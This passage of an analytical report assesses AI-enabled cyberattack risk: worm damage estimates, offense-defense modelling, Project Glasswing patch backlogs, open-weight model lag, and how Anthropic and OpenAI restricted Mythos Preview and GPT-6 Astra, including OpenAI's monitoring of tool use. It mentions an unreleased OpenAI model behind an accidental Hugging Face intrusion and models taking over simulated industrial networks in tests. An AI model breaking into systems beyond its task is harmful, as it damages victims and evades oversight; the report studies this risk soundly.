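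Attackers may not need the most advanced abilities. Weak passwords let attackers into hundreds of firewalls, several companies' systems and some of the exposed Siemens controllers. A criminal who can make money this way has little reason to spend days developing a browser exploit. None of these attackers appeared to want mass casualties.

Another possible explanation is that laboratory tests exaggerate what models can do, since most leave out defenders. The accidental break-ins are evidence against this, at least for ordinary companies. The victims had not prepared for a test, and most of those known to have been asked had noticed nothing. Hugging Face did notice, and its defences are the closest among the victims to those of a well-run infrastructure company.

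With industrial equipment, by contrast, attacks in the field have gone further than the published tests of AI models. Attackers have reached controllers at working utilities and affected the water pressure in several towns, while the tests have got no further than a simulation and one controller on a bench. The attackers could choose utilities that had left their systems unsecured, whereas researchers were testing whether a model could break into secured ones.

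Open-weight models may eventually help distinguish between these explanations. If safeguards are mainly what holds attackers back, investigators should start to find more AI-built zero-days soon after a model as capable as Astra becomes available to download. If attackers are satisfied with exploiting weak passwords, such a model might change little until system owners fix those passwords.

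## Estimates of how much damage is possible

No known cyberattack has cost hundreds of billions of dollars or killed thousands of people, so estimates of whether one could must rely on extrapolation from smaller attacks or on expert judgement. Both are weaker evidence than a test or a recorded attack because they depend on guesses, but they are still useful for finding out which guesses affect the estimates most.

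### OpenAI's three scenarios

OpenAI planned Astra's safeguards against malicious users around three catastrophes: a self-spreading exploit, disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the financial system. For each one, the company assessed whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs to find flaws, build reliable exploits, chain the steps together and stay inside a network. It considered both small and well-resourced operations. OpenAI published no estimate of the damage from the first two scenarios, and its only figure for the third is "multibillion-dollar".

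### The worm scenario

Few public models connect an AI system's hacking ability to an amount of harm. The most detailed one covers the first scenario and comes from Halstead and Righetti (2026), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of computers. Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because NotPetya and WannaCry, the two big worms of 2017, may be the most expensive cyberattacks ever, and partly because a single difficult step seems to hold most attackers back.

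That step is building what they call an elite exploit. It must infect a machine without anyone clicking on or opening anything, let the attacker run any code remotely, give at least administrator rights, and work on more than 10 million machines.

The history of worms and the prices of their components support the idea that getting a powerful exploit is the bottleneck. Halstead and Righetti examined 17 major worms released between 1998 and 2023. Individuals probably wrote many of those released before 2005, when email filters were poor and few people installed patches. The only ones since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, which both appeared within eleven weeks of a leak of exploits from the US National Security Agency (NSA). NSA analysts had reportedly spent nearly a year on the most important of these exploits, EternalBlue. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while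 the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000.

But the leak is also evidence against the idea. It made the exploits available to everyone, yet the two worms that did great damage came from states. Someone of unknown skill built a worm, EternalRocks, from seven of the leaked tools, but it carried nothing destructive, and its author abandoned it after press coverage. WannaCry, which the US government attributes to North Korea, was full of mistakes. Turning an exploit into a working worm must therefore be fairly hard too.

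Astra's two best-known successes would not count as elite exploits, because its browser attack required a victim to open a web page and its operating-system attack required an account on the machine. Mythos Preview's exploit for FreeBSD came closer, but too few machines run FreeBSD for it to count.

### How large the loss could be

WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours. It then slowed sharply because a researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before encrypting anything, which acted as a kill switch. Up to that point the number of infections had been doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. Halstead and Righetti calculated what would have happened if the doubling had continued, with no kill switch and no patch, and with a constant cost per machine:

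| Extra hours of spread | Computers infected | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230,000 | $2 billion |
| 2 | 737,000 | $6 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion |

They consider the larger figures much too high. A worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect and as owners disconnect their networks. A company that has already stopped work because a tenth of its computers are down loses little more when the rest fail.

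The total depends as much on the cost per machine as on how far the worm spreads. This calculation implies about $8,700 for each infected computer. Halstead and Righetti summarise worm scenarios from 2019 in which Lloyd's, the London insurance market, used figures that imply about $2,600 per computer. At that cost, the 24 million infections would cause $62 billion in damage instead of $210 billion.

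Two other calculations start from Ukrainian officials' statements about NotPetya. The finance minister put the loss at 0.5% of Ukraine's GDP, and the same share of the world economy would be $408 billion. Another official's statement implies that the worm ruined 5% of the country's computers. Halstead and Righetti put the cost of replacing 5% of the world's computers at $25 billion, although their inputs (100 million computers at $500 each) give $50 billion. They don't place much trust in either official's number.

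Lloyd's instead estimated how many companies in each sector a worm would infect and how long they would be unable to operate. It called the scenarios unlikely but plausible.

| | Mildest | Middle | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices running the targeted systems | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| What the worm does | Encrypts files | Encrypts files | Encrypts files and deletes backups |
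| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Knock-on loss to other businesses | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

In the mildest case, downtime causes most of the $59 billion in direct losses. Lost productivity and consumption account for $50 billion, cleanup for $8 billion and ransoms for $1 billion.

Lloyd's may have underestimated the spread. The worm in its scenario arrives by email and needs an employee to open a file, which an elite exploit would not need. Lloyd's also assumed that a worm could infect at most about 40% of a company's computers, yet NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank. However, defences have improved since 2017. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 user whom WannaCry had infected, and modern security software looks for suspicious behaviour as well as known malware.

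Halstead and Righetti estimate that a major worm today could cause $10 billion to about $150 billion in damage. They interpret OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, "hundreds of billions" of dollars, as anything over $100 billion, so the top of their range exceeds it. If the phrase means at least $200 billion, even Lloyd's most severe scenario falls just short. A worm could therefore plausibly cause a loss near the threshold, but only if nearly everything goes well for the attacker.

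### The yearly risk, worked through

To turn these losses into a yearly risk, Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to state programmes with 1,000 staff. For each class they estimate the chance that its members could carry out the attack and the chance that at least one member is willing to. They multiply the two to get *p*, the class's yearly chance of launching a worm. They then combine the classes using the version of the many-actors formula that lets *p* differ between classes.

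The table uses their own middle estimates. The last column multiplies the other three.

| Class of attacker | Can build an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work | At least one is willing | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of 10 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State team of 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
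| State programme of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these give a 4.2% chance of at least one attack in a year, and nearly all of the risk comes from states. If the worm did $10 billion of damage, the expected loss would be about $420 million a year, and if it did $150 billion, about $6.3 billion.

Halstead and Righetti then imagine that a study finds AI has enabled a quarter of individual professionals to build elite exploits within three months of full-time work. If this changes only one cell of the table, from 0.1% to 25%, the individual professionals' yearly chance rises to 1.7% and the total to 5.8%. The total rises little despite the large gain in ability because the rest of the work has become the bottleneck. If the AI also did the rest of the work, raising the chance of success at it from 8% to 100%, the total would rise to about 25% and the expected loss would be $2.5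 billion to $37 billion a year.

On these numbers, a model that only writes exploits therefore matters much less than one that can also build and test the worm. Halstead and Righetti think a model would probably gain both skills together, since both depend on general programming ability. Their full simulation, which draws each input from a range instead of using a single figure, gives an extra loss of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

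Treating everyone in a class as equally capable causes a problem here. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, so a quarter of them would be thousands of people. If ten of the 10,000 were willing to release a worm, the chance that at least one of those ten was in the able quarter would be 94%, not 25%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge in a footnote that they should perhaps have modeled the number of actors separately. Doing so would raise the estimated risk from individuals.

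AI also gives the ability to build such worms to people who are more willing to use them. States can already build them but have more reasons than individuals to hold back, including the danger that a worm will spread to their own country, as NotPetya did to Russia. AI could also increase the damage by catching mistakes like WannaCry's kill switch and by supplying zero-days.

The 85% figure overstates the evidence that people are willing to cause damage. Only four of the 17 historical worms damaged data, and individuals probably wrote just two of those, ILOVEYOU and SirCam. Many early authors seem to have wanted attention or proof of their skill, though one willing person among tens of thousands would be enough.

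### What experts and forecasters expected

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute helped them run the survey in two rounds between July 2025 and January 2026. Participants read a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' own estimates to avoid influencing the answers.

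| Median answer for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, if AI gives hackers elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over the chance with no further AI progress | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage if AI gives hackers elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

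These answers assume that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards, so they don't describe Astra as OpenAI sells it.

The two groups agree more on how much AI progress would increase the expected damage than on the total. Halstead and Righetti think even the estimates that assume no further AI progress are too high, because worms since 2009 have cost an average of about $1 billion a year. The estimates may exceed that average partly because they include very unlikely disasters. The median respondent in each group saw about a one-in-a-thousand chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, even with no further AI progress. That possibility alone would add $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected loss. A loss of $1 trillion or more would be far above OpenAI's threshold, but the record of past attacks can't confirm or refute such a small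 probability.

Respondents disagreed most about people's intentions and about attackers of moderate ability. Halstead and Righetti estimated a 4% chance that at least one team of ten experienced hackers would be willing, while the median expert said 60% and the median superforecaster 90%. Some experts gave states such as North Korea a 1% to 5% chance of being able to build an elite exploit, while others said more than 50%.

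Eight experts took part in the first round and four in the second. Halstead and Righetti picked them because they were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study. The respondents couldn't discuss their answers. With so few people, one unusual answer can move the median a long way, and agreement between the groups may partly reflect the briefing they had all read.

The forecasts of when AI will reach the elite-exploit level now look too late. The median expert expected it in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the study's summary and main text differ by a year). Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now call the dates conservative, and find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would already qualify.

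### Banks and machinery

Neither of OpenAI's other two scenarios has a comparable estimate. For the financial system, past thefts give a rough sense of scale. Halstead and Righetti mention that North Korean hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. A thief would have to repeat the larger theft more than 130 times to reach $200 billion. Theft moves money without destroying it, so the loss to society is smaller than the sum stolen. An intruder who halted payments or corrupted ownership records could do far more harm than a thief.

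Stuxnet's cost suggests that a model that writes exploits would take over only a small part of the work in a similar attack on an industrial system. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates of $3 million to $20 million for the malware and its exploits. The whole operation, including spies and replica centrifuges, reportedly cost $1 billion to $2 billion. The software was therefore at most about 2% of the total, and an attacker who got it for free would still have had to pay for the rest. A cruder saboteur could avoid much of that expense, since Stuxnet's makers were paying for secrecy and precision. The attackers in Poland, for example, stopped a turbine after a week of study.

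### What former officials fear

In February 2026, Axios' *The Big One* reported interviews with seven former senior officials and security experts about what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like. Several pointed to water and electricity. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, feared that attackers would cut the power and disable the backup systems needed to restore it. Michael Sulmeyer, who used to run cyber policy at the Pentagon, worried most about hospitals, because someone could ask a model to find vulnerable ones and try to knock them offline.

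Others were more afraid of accidents. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, suggested that a state that has already hacked into another country's food or water systems might cause an outage by losing control of its own AI agent. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried that leaders who rely on AI both to carry out attacks and to detect them might act on AI output that sounds certain but is wrong.

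Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected an attack on a few targets or one industry, because he thought attackers would be foolish to spend their most powerful tools on every target at once. His reasoning depends on powerful exploits being scarce. It would be less convincing if a model could easily produce new ones, and it does not apply to an attacker who wants as much destruction as possible.

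Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, was the most certain. He said an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured", perhaps in one year, perhaps in five. He named Russia as a possible culprit, and most of the others were also talking about states. Sulmeyer's hospital example would be the easiest for a lone criminal to attempt. Panetta came close to OpenAI's warning when he said nobody can control who gets tools able to "paralyze a country".

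These interviews are good evidence about which systems experienced people consider fragile, but poor evidence about probability. Some of the seven have presumably seen classified assessments. However, Axios asked what worried them most, which encourages people to describe bad scenarios, and the published answers include no loss figures and almost no odds. The seven have also worked in the same institutions and may share blind spots.

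### Lives depend on how long the outage lasts

All the worm estimates are in dollars. Halstead and Righetti deliberately left out physical damage and harm to health, so their figures can't be used to judge whether an attack would reach OpenAI's threshold for casualties.

The number of infected machines is a poor guide to the number of deaths. A worm that wiped 20 million office computers could cost tens of billions of dollars and kill hardly anyone, while a much smaller attack could be deadly if it kept a large city without water for a month. Financial damage and danger to life overlap most at hospitals, such as the two that NotPetya hit in Pennsylvania, though a hospital can send patients elsewhere if others nearby are still working.

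A long loss of power or water is the most plausible route to mass deaths, because so much else depends on them. Most people can get through a few hours with batteries, stored water and backup generators. After some weeks the generators may have no fuel, and without power the pumps that supply water and remove sewage stop too. The 2015 attack on Ukraine cut off 225,000 customers for at most six hours, which is at most about 56,000 customer-days without power. A 30-day outage affecting a million customers would be 30 million customer-days, more than 500 times as much. Most of that increase comes from the longer duration, since the number of customers is only about four times larger.

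How long an outage lasts depends largely on whether the attack breaks equipment and whether anyone has spares. As an invented example, suppose an attack ruins 50 large machines of the same type, utilities hold 10 spares, and factories can deliver two more a month. Replacing them all would take 20 months. With 40 spares, it would take five. The extra spares wouldn't prevent intrusions, but they would shorten the outage just as much even if the attacker's model could break all software.

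This is also why Panetta's fear about backups deserves more attention than the number of systems an attacker can enter. To keep the power off for weeks, an attacker would have to break equipment at many sites or repeatedly undo the repairs, over an area too large for neighbouring utilities to help. Each plant has its own layout and protections, so the attacker would have to repeat much of the study for each one. A model that could study dozens of plants at once would remove that obstacle, but no published test has tried this with even two.

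## What defenders gain from the same models

Attackers and repair teams both start by finding a flaw and proving that it is real. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, divides the work into four tasks: discovering a flaw, validating it, writing a patch, and checking the patch. Writing patches mainly helps defenders, but either side can use the other three skills.

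Defense and attack overlap most clearly in validation, which means proving that a suspected flaw is real. The proof is usually an input that triggers the flaw, and sometimes a complete exploit. The people who maintain a program want this proof because automated tools raise many false alarms. They can also run it again after the repair to check that the flaw is gone. An attacker with the same proof is part of the way to a break-in. AI developers would therefore find it very hard to build a model that is excellent at repair but useless for attack.

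### When more effort favours the defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out who benefits when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a product has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect to hold is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

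The attacker's zero-days are the flaws it finds that the defender has missed. Suppose a product has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect nine zero-days. If each finds 50, it can expect 25. Beyond that point the number falls, to nine when each side finds 90 and to zero when both find everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps along a border that a large one would fill.

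The defender has to search very thoroughly to gain much from this. If a program has 100 flaws, an attacker is no worse off when both sides find 90 than when both find 10. With equal efforts, the expected number of zero-days drops below one only when the defender finds 99 flaws out of 100, or 999 out of 1,000. The defender does better against someone working alone, who will rarely match a software company's effort. A person who finds five of the 100 flaws can expect 4.5 zero-days if the company has found 10, but only 0.5 if it has found 90.

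The argument only works if the number of flaws is finite. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that this is true of any fixed system, but companies keep changing their software. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) therefore models new flaws appearing while repairs wait in a queue, and concludes that finding flaws faster is not enough to protect anyone. AI may also be adding flaws. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) warn about programs that people with little coding expertise now produce with AI and use in everyday business.

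There is no sign yet that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is running out. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 publicly recorded vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Where they could date the code, serious flaws at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often as the year before. Older studies disagree about whether searching ever exhausts the supply. One found no clear decline in discoveries in mature software, while another found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits.

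The argument also works only if a flaw becomes useless to the attacker once both sides have found it. Garfinkel and Dafoe count only zero-days, so they drop a flaw from their total once the defender knows about it. But attackers can still exploit it as an N-day until owners install a patch.

One of their simplifications, that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, is too pessimistic for defenders. They note that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defence. By one estimate from before capable AI, outsiders rediscovered only 5.7% of secretly held zero-days each year. In October 2026, by contrast, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and somebody tried to exploit it before the agreed date for publishing the details. Overlap therefore helps defenders only if they repair flaws quickly, since attackers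 are also more likely to find any that remain.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched the largest test of this idea, *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 7 April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that build or maintain critical software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could search their own products for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic also searched open-source software.

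By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) progress report. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in Firefox in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* by Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026). Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

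Open-source software has a fuller record. These are the totals that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models suspected a flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |

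Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without first getting an outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. It also confirmed many flaws that it lacked the capacity to report.

In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average can only include flaws already patched, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported by then, so it is a poor guide to how long the rest will take. Anthropic expected many more patches within the 90 days that finders customarily allow before they publish details.

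Outsiders have questioned the data. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy" in the low number of patches and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, went through the company's public ledger after a late August update. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

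Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94% confirmation rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers will not fix. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after finding that many of its reports duplicated one another. These problems make it uncertain exactly how many serious flaws Mythos Preview has found, but they do not weaken the conclusion that repairs lag far behind discoveries. Between late August and 2 November, the number of suspected flaws grew by roughly 1,200 a week and the number of patched ones by about 21. At that pace, maintainers would need about four years to patch the remaining flaws already reported to them, though some of those reports will turn out to be wrong or unimportant.

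### Who has to do the repairs

Some other programmes have done much better and others about as badly, depending largely on how their reports reach the people who can fix the code. Lbath and colleagues compared several, including two automated testing services that predate the use of AI to find flaws.

| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, by October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
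| Anthropic, after outside review, by November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly, by November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| Patch the Planet, by November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| OSS-Fuzz, built into maintainers' routines, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| syzbot, for the Linux kernel, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |

Big Sleep sends a few selected reports, while Anthropic and Patch the Planet send thousands to people who often work unpaid. The programmes also differ in what they search and how serious the flaws are, so how the reports are sent may not fully explain the gap. But maintainers were leaving most flaws reported in bulk unrepaired long before AI was involved, as syzbot's 26% repair rate shows.

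Companies that search their own code can assign staff to the repairs. Three software vendors reported shipping many times more fixes than before. Customers of a Claude security tool used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own software. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners, had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes. Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. Models can help repair flaws as well as find them, although a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust a patch from a stranger.

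Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, found in 2025 that most reports written by AI were invalid and wasted his time. In 2026 he described a high volume of good ones, which still take time. Of Mythos Preview's first five findings in curl, Garrity notes, one was a confirmed vulnerability, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are badly short of capacity, and some have asked it to slow down.

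### Patching an office and patching a plant

Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines. Half had the patch after 27 days where updates installed silently, and after 41 days where people had to act. Inside companies, an update to ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

Attackers often move faster than that. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Among those it listed within 90 days of publication, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The delay has not shortened noticeably since capable models appeared, but tests suggest it could. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026. The model turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases before users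 received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

Owners of industrial systems have good reasons to patch more slowly. Like the Pentagon's weapons programmes, they may need a long time to test a patch, and they may have to stop the process to install it. If a plant can install patches only during a yearly maintenance shutdown, a patch that arrives at a random time will wait six months on average, even if testing takes no time. Few measurements exist of how long plants take to patch their equipment.

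Many patches must also go through more steps before they protect anyone. Anthropic's list of disclosed flaws includes a serious one in open62541, an open-source library that lets industrial machines exchange data. A corrected library helps a plant only after the equipment's maker has built it into new firmware and the plant has installed that firmware. If the maker has stopped supporting the product, the plant never gets the new firmware. Publishing the flaw may then leave the plant worse off, because attackers learn about a weakness that will stay open. And a patch doesn't protect a controller that is exposed to the internet with its default password, like some of those in the recent Siemens campaign.

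### How long the head start lasts

Defenders with early access to a model have a head start until attackers can use an equally good one without restrictions. The release of an open-weight model that good would end the head start, and theft or successful misuse of a restricted model could end it sooner.

In July 2026, Kimi K3's results suggested that the gap between open-weight and closed models was still wide. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, the browser-flaw benchmark, according to the British and American assessment that Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. The previous best open-weight model had scored 24%. Kimi K3 gained partial credit but never ran code of its choosing by exploiting any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20. It also took over a simulated company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

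That picture was outdated within weeks. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues report, GLM 5.3 built complete browser-engine exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GLM 5.3 came out four months after the first Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview. Estimates of the general lag vary with what they measure. The research group Epoch AI, for example, compares overall ability rather than hacking skill.

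| Who made the estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | GLM 5.3 and the leading American models | About 4 months |
| AISI, according to The Decoder | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
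| Lbath and colleagues | First documented expert-level searches of real software | About 14 months |

The 14 months are an upper limit, since people may use a model for some time before anyone documents it. Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the head start. With an eight-month head start, a downloadable model as capable as Astra would appear in May 2027, a month later than AISI's figures imply.

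Defenders also have to be able to use the time. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that many small hospitals and water utilities cannot run such models themselves. OpenAI plans to reach them through security firms and other intermediaries. Attackers can use AI tools without a standard method for assuring their quality, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the lack of one makes critical sectors struggle to adopt them.

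### What six months are worth

A head start of six months is worth far more to some defenders than to others. Suppose owners install a patch at a steady rate, so that the number of unpatched machines halves in every period of length *h*. After *t* months, the share still unpatched is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

With a half-life of one month, the number of machines halves six times in six months, leaving 1/64, or about 2%. With a half-life of three years, six months is only a sixth of the half-life, and 89% remain. The half-lives in the table are invented, although one month is close to the 27 days in the study of silent updates.

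| Half-life | Unpatched after 4 months | After 6 months | After 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| One year | 79% | 71% | 63% |
| Three years | 93% | 89% | 86% |

For equipment with a three-year patching half-life, it makes little difference whether the open-weight lag is four months or eight. Doubling the head start from six months to a year would still leave 79% of the machines unpatched. Installing patches faster would help more than extending the head start, since cutting the half-life to one year would leave 71% unpatched after six months.

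These figures make the defenders' position look better than it is, because they assume that the patch exists on the first day. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a long-running disclosure programme, vendors have taken a median of 96 to 119 days to release a fix in every year since 2016. If making the patch takes three and a half of the six months, 18% of the fast-updating machines and 95% of the slow ones are still unpatched when the head start ends. Real owners also vary more than the formula allows, and the slowest may never update.

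If a product runs on 100 million computers, the remaining 2% is 2 million vulnerable machines. That is a disaster for their owners, but it is far fewer than the 10 million that Halstead and Righetti require for an elite worm exploit. A saboteur who wants to attack one particular plant, however, needs only that plant to be unpatched, and with a three-year half-life it very probably is.

### Defences that do not wait for a patch

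The most thoroughly tested alternative is to write software with fewer flaws. Many serious flaws let an attacker read or overwrite memory that a program should not touch. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. As Google moved new Android code to such languages, the share of Android's vulnerabilities that were memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defences and rated it strong only for this one.

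Memory-safe languages such as Rust mostly protect new code. AI models can translate old programs into Rust, but so far only programs of up to a few thousand lines. A controller already installed in a plant isn't protected until someone replaces its software, which faces the same delays as installing a patch.

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program behaves as its specification requires. One vendor reported using AI to prove that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries cannot crash, although only for inputs up to a certain size. That is a much weaker guarantee than security. Verified systems have also tended to fail where they connect to unverified parts. If models make proofs easy to produce, a small safety controller would be a more promising candidate than an entire operating system because it has less code to prove correct.

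Owners can also limit how far an intruder gets. Google's Chrome browser now keeps websites in separate compartments, and within six months reports of one type of attack across those compartments fell from nine to two. Separating a plant's control network from its office network applies the same principle. In AISI's industrial simulation, the early version of Mythos Preview failed to cross between the two networks, but the next version succeeded. A stronger form of separation uses hardware that lets data leave the plant but physically cannot carry commands in. Governments recommend isolating equipment that nobody can patch, though Lbath and colleagues found no measurements of how well isolation works.

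Geer and colleagues proposed diversity as the remedy for software monocultures, but it may be harder to get from AI than it looks. In one benchmark, researchers had models write three versions of the same program so that a flaw in one would not affect the others. The three versions gave only 43% of the benefit that independent ones would have, presumably because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

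None of the studies behind these 15 defences tested them against an AI attacker. Running equipment by hand, as crews did in Ukraine in 2015, is the defence whose value depends least on whether the attacker uses AI. A small water utility may find it easier to practise manual operation twice a year than to patch every controller it owns.

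## How developers and governments have decided on release

So far, the developer of a capable model has usually decided who gets access first, and therefore whether defenders get a head start on attackers. Developers made that decision in very different ways in 2026. They have four main options.

| Option | Example from 2026 | Who can use the dangerous abilities | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | The unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion | Only the developer's staff | Outside defenders gain nothing |
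| Give it to selected defenders | Claude Mythos Preview, April | Organisations the developer chose | Everyone else has to wait |
| Release it with dangerous uses blocked | GPT-6 Astra, September | Vetted users, and anyone who gets past the blocks | Honest users meet refusals |
| Release it openly | Kimi K3, July | Anyone with enough computing power | Nobody can take it back |

A developer can combine these options or switch between them, but open release is permanent, and outsiders may have little time to examine a model beforehand. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the full model by 27 July. In a preliminary assessment published on 23 July, British and American government testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

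These decisions are imperfect evidence of how large the risk is. To use invented numbers, if releasing a model adds a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack costing $200 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year, and society gains only if the release is worth more than that. The developer weighs release differently because it collects the revenue, while hospitals, utilities and their customers would bear most of the loss. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI considers sales for defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue.

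Holding back a finished product costs money, so it is better evidence that a developer takes the danger seriously. But it may also be a way to promote the model, since calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is impressive. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that companies competing for investment have mixed product announcements with alarming statements about how dangerous their models might be.

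### Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It named 11 launch partners, including Google, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced.

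Anthropic restricted the model because it wanted defenders to start first and did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It intended the restriction to be temporary, and planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model and eventually let customers use models like Mythos widely.

Access has since widened from partners Anthropic chose to any applicant who qualifies. This took six months, with an interruption in June when the US government intervened. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply to use its models with fewer blocks. The program now has three tiers, all of which include a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

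Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported during those months are still unpatched, so the restriction provided less protection than one would expect from the number of flaws found. But it did give Anthropic time to build its filters, which it would not have had with a general release in April.

### Astra, from suspicion to release

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

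In addition to the two-week training pause that followed the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI reported on 18 August that a significant number of these jobs were still waiting, and that it was moving safety research into the new environments first.

By then OpenAI was also monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. The monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing as the work it covered. Staff had 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert was false, and OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they couldn't.

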